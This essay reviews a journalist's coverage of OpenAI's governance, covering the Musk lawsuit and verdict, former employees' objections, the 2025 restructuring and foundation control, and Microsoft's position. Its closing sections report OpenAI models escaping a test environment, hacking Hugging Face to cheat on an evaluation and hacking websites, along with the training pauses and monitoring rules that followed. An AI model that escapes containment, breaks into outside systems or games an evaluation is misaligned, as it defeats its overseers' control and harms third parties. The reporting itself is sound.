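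The extracts also damage Musk. In notes of a September 2017 call, he asked how OpenAI could "transition from non-profit" to something "essentially philanthropic" that would be a "B-corp or C-corp or something". He wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form". His court filing quoted the philanthropic part and left out the rest. The notes support a point Kahn added to his newsletter in 2024, that Musk had been willing to see OpenAI go into business.

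### Why was there a trial at all?

Kahn wrote that he was surprised the case had reached a jury. He had "long-assumed" that Musk's goal was the lawsuit itself, and had expected him to settle at the last minute. By then he thought Musk wanted to frighten investors away from OpenAI and use discovery to embarrass its leaders. Investors did not seem to be frightened, since OpenAI had closed a $122 billion funding round in March at a valuation of $852 billion. But discovery had largely succeeded in embarrassing OpenAI's leaders before the trial began, which is partly why the testimony produced so few surprises.

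Kahn based his explanation on a message that OpenAI's lawyers had made public that weekend. They said Musk had contacted Brockman about a settlement shortly before the trial, and Brockman had suggested that both sides drop their claims. Musk replied that by the end of the week "you and Sam will be the most hated men in America". The judge did not admit the message as evidence. Kahn concluded that Musk believed a trial could do more damage. The message supports him, since Musk threatened reputations and did not predict a legal victory, but people also make threats to get better terms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Altman also accused Musk in court of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit Musk's own AI company.

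Kahn thought the trial was mostly "a distraction" when it came to working out who should control advanced AI. He thought two government decisions mattered far more. The first was the Trump administration's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused the government's contract terms for supplying AI to the US military. A federal appeals court in Washington was about to hear Anthropic's challenge, and Kahn expected the case to affect the balance of power between the state and industry. The second was the White House's move to what Kahn called "a mandate" that it see new models early and "essentially license their release".

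He overstated the second. In the news section of the same newsletter, he reported that the White House was still "weighing" an executive order, and that some officials wanted early access without any power to block a release, which would be much weaker than licensing. But his low opinion of the trial was reasonable. The court had to decide what a few men had promised one another and what they owed as a result. When Musk's lawyers asked what the computer scientist Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, the judge ruled out existential risk, the possibility that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

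### Musk loses on timing

The case ended before that point, on 18 May, when the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims and filed in August 2024, but the jury found that he knew of OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, according to Swift and Miller (2026), in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the breach. The Decoder noted that the jurors answered only the timing questions on their verdict form, so they never decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it.

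The American Bazaar reported that Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge thought he would have difficulty there. The question of when someone learned of a wrong is factual, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's factual findings. Goldman wrote that the judge said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that, eight days after the verdict, Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims.

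Kahn was right that Musk would probably lose, but he didn't mention the time limit in either of his newsletters. His own reasons, the missing contract and the doubtful standing, remain untested. He came closest with the emails he added in 2024, because they raised the question of how much Musk had known and how early, on which Musk eventually lost. Kahn was also right that discovery would embarrass OpenAI's leaders, and wrong, as he admitted, to expect a settlement. The verdict did not provide the better definition of AGI he had hoped for.

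Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the governance of mission-driven organisations at Tufts University, took a view close to the one Kahn held in 2024. He said in Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* that the issue Musk raised "has merit" even if Musk was a poor messenger. He was kinder than Kahn about the trial, which he thought had at least brought the issue into public view. But he wanted an explanation from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had approved the restructuring. Some of OpenAI's former employees had turned to the same officials a year before.

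### The former employees' case

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had resigned in May 2024, objected on X within days of the first reports that the nonprofit would give up control. Krueger wrote that nonprofit governance and the profit cap were "part of why I joined in 2019", and that removing them felt like "a step in the wrong direction". Kahn and colleagues quoted the post in their October 2024 investigation, misspelling the name as "Kreuger".

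They also reported that some current employees were "not unhappy about the changes" because they hoped for fewer internal fights now that colleagues they considered too academic, or too worried about safety, were leaving. The article gave no names or numbers, so readers can't tell how common this view was. It also had little to do with legal structure, since someone could be glad to see those colleagues go and still want the nonprofit in charge.

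Twelve former employees took the objection to court on 11 April 2025, when they asked to be heard in Musk's federal case. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that most of them had worked on safety, alignment or policy. They included Krueger, Kokotajlo and Adler. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed their request. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) quoted their argument that if the nonprofit gave up its controlling role, "that would fundamentally violate its mission". They said it would also betray the employees and donors who had relied on OpenAI's commitments, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025).

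One of the twelve, Todor Markov, explained in a separate declaration why he no longer trusted those commitments. He accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements that barred departing employees from criticising OpenAI. Markov concluded that the charter had been "a smoke screen" that helped recruit idealists but did not constrain the company. He worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, and he told Goldman that he would "lose a lot of money" if Musk won.

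Twelve days later, five of the twelve joined more than two dozen academics, campaigners and other former employees in an open letter to the attorneys general. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine former employees among the signatories, but the published list has ten, including Page Hedley, whose name comes first.

The letter, published as Not for Private Gain (2025), explains most fully why its signatories wanted enforceable control rather than more promises. They pointed out that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. The nonprofit's directors had to put that purpose first even if the business never made money, and the attorneys general could take them to court if they didn't. The December 2024 plan would transfer control to a public benefit corporation. Only shareholders could sue over how its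 directors balanced profit against the public benefit, and shareholders would usually want more profit.

OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A nonprofit board would need a reason connected with the mission to abandon that pledge. The signatories feared that a PBC could repeat the pledge and then drop it whenever it became expensive. They did not think a large payment to the nonprofit would make up for this, and compared such a deal to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

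They also listed promises they thought OpenAI had already broken, including the 20% compute pledge that Kahn had investigated. They stated as fact that OpenAI had reneged on that pledge, though the evidence did not fully prove it. They also had to guess about parts of the plan. They listed six safeguards but marked only two as certain to disappear, because OpenAI had not yet said what would happen to several of the others.

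A more serious problem is that a legal duty protects the public only if somebody enforces it. The signatories conceded that the existing safeguards "were apparently not enough" to stop OpenAI's management from trying to remove them, so they asked for an independent board with its own staff, budget and access to information. Such a board would have addressed part of what went wrong in November 2023, but it would not have given the directors another source of chips or cash.

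Kahn agreed with the former employees that OpenAI had left its founding purpose behind. But he did not say in either newsletter on the lawsuit that the nonprofit should keep control, and in 2023 he had called the structure the former employees wanted to save a time bomb. Kahn's name is also on the article that quoted Krueger, but that article did not take sides, and Goldman alone wrote the two reports of April 2025.

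### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI told Goldman that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that the mission would stay the same. It said it was adopting the same legal form as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". It repeated that remark in response to the open letter, whose organisers replied that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed it worked at Anthropic. Neither of OpenAI's statements dealt with the former employees' main objection, which was that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear.

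OpenAI made its stronger argument in court, where it said that its competitors could offer investors and recruits ordinary shares while it could not, and that recent investors had insisted on the right to get their money back if it failed to simplify its finances. This was a real handicap for a company that needed tens of billions of dollars, and it explains why OpenAI wanted to remove the profit caps. But Not for Private Gain's signatories pointed out that OpenAI had never explained why removing the caps meant removing nonprofit control as well. Less than two weeks after they published the letter, OpenAI announced a revised plan that replaced the caps with ordinary shares and left the nonprofit in control.

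## What did the restructuring change, and were Kahn's concerns borne out?

The plan OpenAI announced in May 2025 was its third position on nonprofit control in eight months. Fortune covered every stage, but Kahn wrote little of the coverage.

### From Altman's notice to the final deal

The first report came from Kahn's colleague Hays (2024), in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company’s non-profit corporate structure will change*. According to two of her sources, Altman said at a staff meeting that OpenAI had outgrown its structure and would move away from nonprofit control, probably in 2025. He did not describe what would replace it. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the nonprofit would "continue to exist", but did not address whether it would keep control.

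Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under state law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI meant "all of humanity".

On 27 December OpenAI confirmed that it wanted to become a public benefit corporation outside the nonprofit's control. It admitted that the reason was money. Hays (2024), in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*, reported OpenAI's statement that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The nonprofit would own shares and run charitable projects in health care, education and science.

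OpenAI dropped that plan on 5 May 2025. Altman told employees that, after discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the nonprofit would stay in control, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune by O'Brien and Beaty (2025), *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. Jennings's office also credited "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. But OpenAI still planned to remove the profit cap, and board chair Bret Taylor would not say how much of the new company the nonprofit would own.

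The table shows what OpenAI proposed at each stage. Most figures for the nonprofit's stake come from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), a follow-up by organisers of the open letter to the attorneys general.

| Stage | Who appoints the directors | Profit cap | Nonprofit's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restructuring | The nonprofit | In force | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the caps |
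| September 2024 | Not stated, but nonprofit control would end | Not stated | Not stated |
| December 2024 | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | Not mentioned, but incompatible with "conventional equity" | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% |
| May 2025 | The nonprofit | Removed | Undisclosed |
| October 2025 | The nonprofit | Removed | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |

Kahn's byline was on the October 2024 investigation that mentioned the coming change. But Fortune's listings of his articles for February and March 2025, and for the month from early September 2025, have no headlines about the plan. Alexei Oreskovic, Fortune's technology editor, wrote the Eye on AI newsletter that followed the May reversal. Beatrice Nolan wrote the one on the final deal because Kahn was travelling back from a conference in Riyadh. Kahn's main contribution was an article about Microsoft,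 written with Goldman, nine days later.

In *OpenAI's retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, Oreskovic (2025) thought the new plan merely hid the conflict between mission and profit until the next crisis. He asked whether the nonprofit would have a real veto and whether new investors could dilute its control, questions that the final terms partly answered.

### What the foundation got

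When the deal closed on 28 October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to further shares that pays out only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. He did not say when it would spend the money.

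In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the foundation had given up most of the profit interest in a company worth well over $500 billion. He compared the deal to a mugging in which the mugger agrees to take only half your money.

That may be right, but it is hard to check. On the 2023 terms that Kahn reported, the nonprofit's main share of profits would begin only after Microsoft and the other shareholders had earned more than $240 billion. Its claim could be worth an enormous amount, but it was worth little unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. The foundation exchanged much of that uncertain claim for shares it could value immediately. Whether the exchange was fair depends on the caps in force in 2025 and the size of the warrant, and OpenAI had published neither. Jennings's office hired the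 investment bank Moelis to examine the deal, but the office's announcement gave no value for what the nonprofit gave up.

The foundation's control comes from a special class of share, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors. New investors can shrink the foundation's 26% stake without affecting that right. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell the business or create other shares that vote on directors. The foundation could give up its Class N shares, but it must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to losing its appointment right. The notice gives the attorney general time to object in court, but not a veto.

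The restructuring gave shareholders one power over the board, the right to remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the October 2025 stakes, and if each ordinary share carries one vote, they would need about 90% of the shares the foundation does not own to remove a director against its wishes, which is impossible without Microsoft. The foundation would also choose the replacement, so this power looks modest, although further share sales would make it easier to use.

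### Who can stop a release?

OpenAI's executives still make the ordinary release decisions under the Preparedness Framework. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, can overrule them by demanding safeguards or halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. California's memorandum commits the company to a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security decisions. The attorneys general cannot halt a release themselves, but they can sue the foundation's directors for neglecting their duties.

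The committee had this power before the deal, under a board resolution of 15 September 2024, three days after OpenAI unveiled o1. OpenAI has not published the resolution. The 2025 agreements made the power harder to remove. The committee must stay in the nonprofit, and the foundation must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority.

The attorneys general also won a rule that the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. If Altman did hurry o1 out to impress investors, as one source told Kahn and his colleagues, a board that approved such a decision today would be breaking this rule. On other matters, the directors can weigh profit against the mission, like those of any other PBC. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where profit and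 the mission can also conflict.

There is a respectable case that the nonprofit has real control, since the foundation chooses the directors, its committee can block a dangerous model, and two states can enforce the terms. A nonprofit-management expert quoted in Northeastern Global News' *What does OpenAI's restructuring mean for the future of the AI industry?* (2025) called the restructuring a smart move that would bring in investment and preserve OpenAI's nonprofit roots. Even Not For Private Gain, which still thought the deal went against OpenAI's charitable mission, called it "a substantial improvement" on the December plan.

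The objections concern who holds the foundation's powers more than the powers themselves. When the deal closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Kolter, attends the company's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI promised that a second director would leave the company's board within a year. Even then, the boards would overlap so much that if the foundation's directors used their power to dismiss the company's directors, they would mostly be dismissing themselves. Kolter's committee also consists of part-time directors overseeing thousands of employees, and Not For Private Gain doubted that they could do this well without their own staff.

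Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. His claim overlooks the board's dismissal of the chief executive in November 2023, but that dismissal lasted only five days, so it supports his argument more than it weakens it. Critics interviewed for San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* also thought the nonprofit was only nominally in charge.

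The foundation previously controlled the management of the whole business. On paper, it now has real control over safety but weaker control over everything else. It also lost the power to decide not to sell AGI, which had been central to OpenAI's founding promise. Under the old terms, Microsoft had no right to AGI. The company must publish OpenAI's charter as its guiding principles, including the pledge to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI. But OpenAI did not write that pledge into the company's certificate of incorporation, so probably nobody can enforce it directly.

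### Microsoft after the deal

Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any models that count as AGI. An independent panel must verify a claim to have reached AGI, whereas OpenAI could previously decide alone. In *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, Nolan (2025) thought Microsoft had won substantial concessions. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, though one analyst told Nolan that Microsoft was struggling to provide it anyway. OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025).

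Microsoft gained more freedom to develop its own AI. Its old contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and had limited the size of the models it could train. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had formed a team to build AI more capable than people. Suleyman told them that Microsoft had "a best-of-both environment" because it could compete with OpenAI while still working with it, but he conceded that self-sufficiency would take several years. The following April, Kahn noted in his newsletter that Suleyman still lacked the computing power to build frontier models.

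The article did not address whether the foundation's control was real, but it does bear on Kahn's 2023 argument that Microsoft's money and chips gave the company control of OpenAI. Microsoft can no longer count on being the only supplier, so a threat to cut off compute would be weaker. It now holds more than a quarter of OpenAI but cannot appoint any directors. In 2024 Kahn speculated that Nadella might want to decouple from OpenAI. The eventual arrangement was looser and friendlier than that, and it suited OpenAI at least as much as Microsoft.

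### The need for money

OpenAI still needed capital. In *OpenAI is a drama company. Will that hurt its IPO chances?*, his newsletter of 7 April 2026, Kahn (2026) asked whether the company could go public that year. He had doubts partly because of a long New Yorker profile that questioned Altman's honesty. Kahn thought it hard to read the profile and conclude that Altman could be trusted, though he acknowledged that many of its facts were already public.

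He then noted that OpenAI had moved its chief operating officer to "special projects" and that the executive in charge of its products was taking medical leave. The Information had reported that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, privately disagreed with Altman's timetable for a share sale and worried about $600 billion in spending commitments over five years. OpenAI replied that Friar and Altman were "fully aligned" on the importance of compute, but its reply did not address the timetable.

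Kahn wondered whether "the wheels are in danger of coming off" at OpenAI. He was commenting on other people's reporting, some of it from unnamed sources, and the same newsletter included the strongest evidence against his worry, which was that OpenAI had just raised $122 billion. He had a stronger case when he asked how long private investors could keep providing such sums. OpenAI had relied on one rich backer in 2023 but relied on a great many by 2026. Kahn expected suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia to keep supporting it because its collapse could hurt them too.

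Oddly, Kahn treated Altman's honesty mainly as a problem for investors. He did not mention the foundation, which by then had the formal power to remove Altman from the company's board.

### Escapes, pauses and a shelved model

That summer Kahn turned to the behaviour of the models. On 21 July 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI's staff did not realise what had happened until Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

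In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was introducing new monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that, under the new rules, an automated system must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the work.

The changes were not enough. In Fortune on 24 September, Kahn and Nolan reported further cases of OpenAI's agents hacking websites, and signs that some might have been active in recent weeks. Two days later, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI was pausing training again after its agents escaped a secure test environment the previous weekend.

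These failures vindicate Kahn's December 2024 complaint that outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for its safety testing. An outside company revealed the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's first repairs failed. But the failures are poor evidence about the effects of the restructuring, because Meta, an ordinary listed company, and Anthropic, a PBC without a nonprofit parent, also disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies during tests. Both blamed the same contractor for mistakenly allowing internet access. OpenAI's agents had also become far more capable since 2024, so the old nonprofit structure was never tested in the same way.

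OpenAI also showed more restraint than Kahn's sources had described in 2024. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Withholding a product is a real sacrifice that outsiders can see. Two years earlier, OpenAI had kept GPT-4o's launch date even though testers begged for more time.

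It is unclear whether the foundation deserves credit for this. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described the decision as OpenAI's own choice, which leaves open whether Kolter's committee pressed for it. The committee could also have halted a release before the restructuring. And any company whose models had just hacked another business would have had reasons to slow down, including lawsuits and nervous customers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also delaying some releases and giving selected partners access first, though Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. The foundation's veto would face a harder test if Altman wanted to release a model and Kolter's committee refused.
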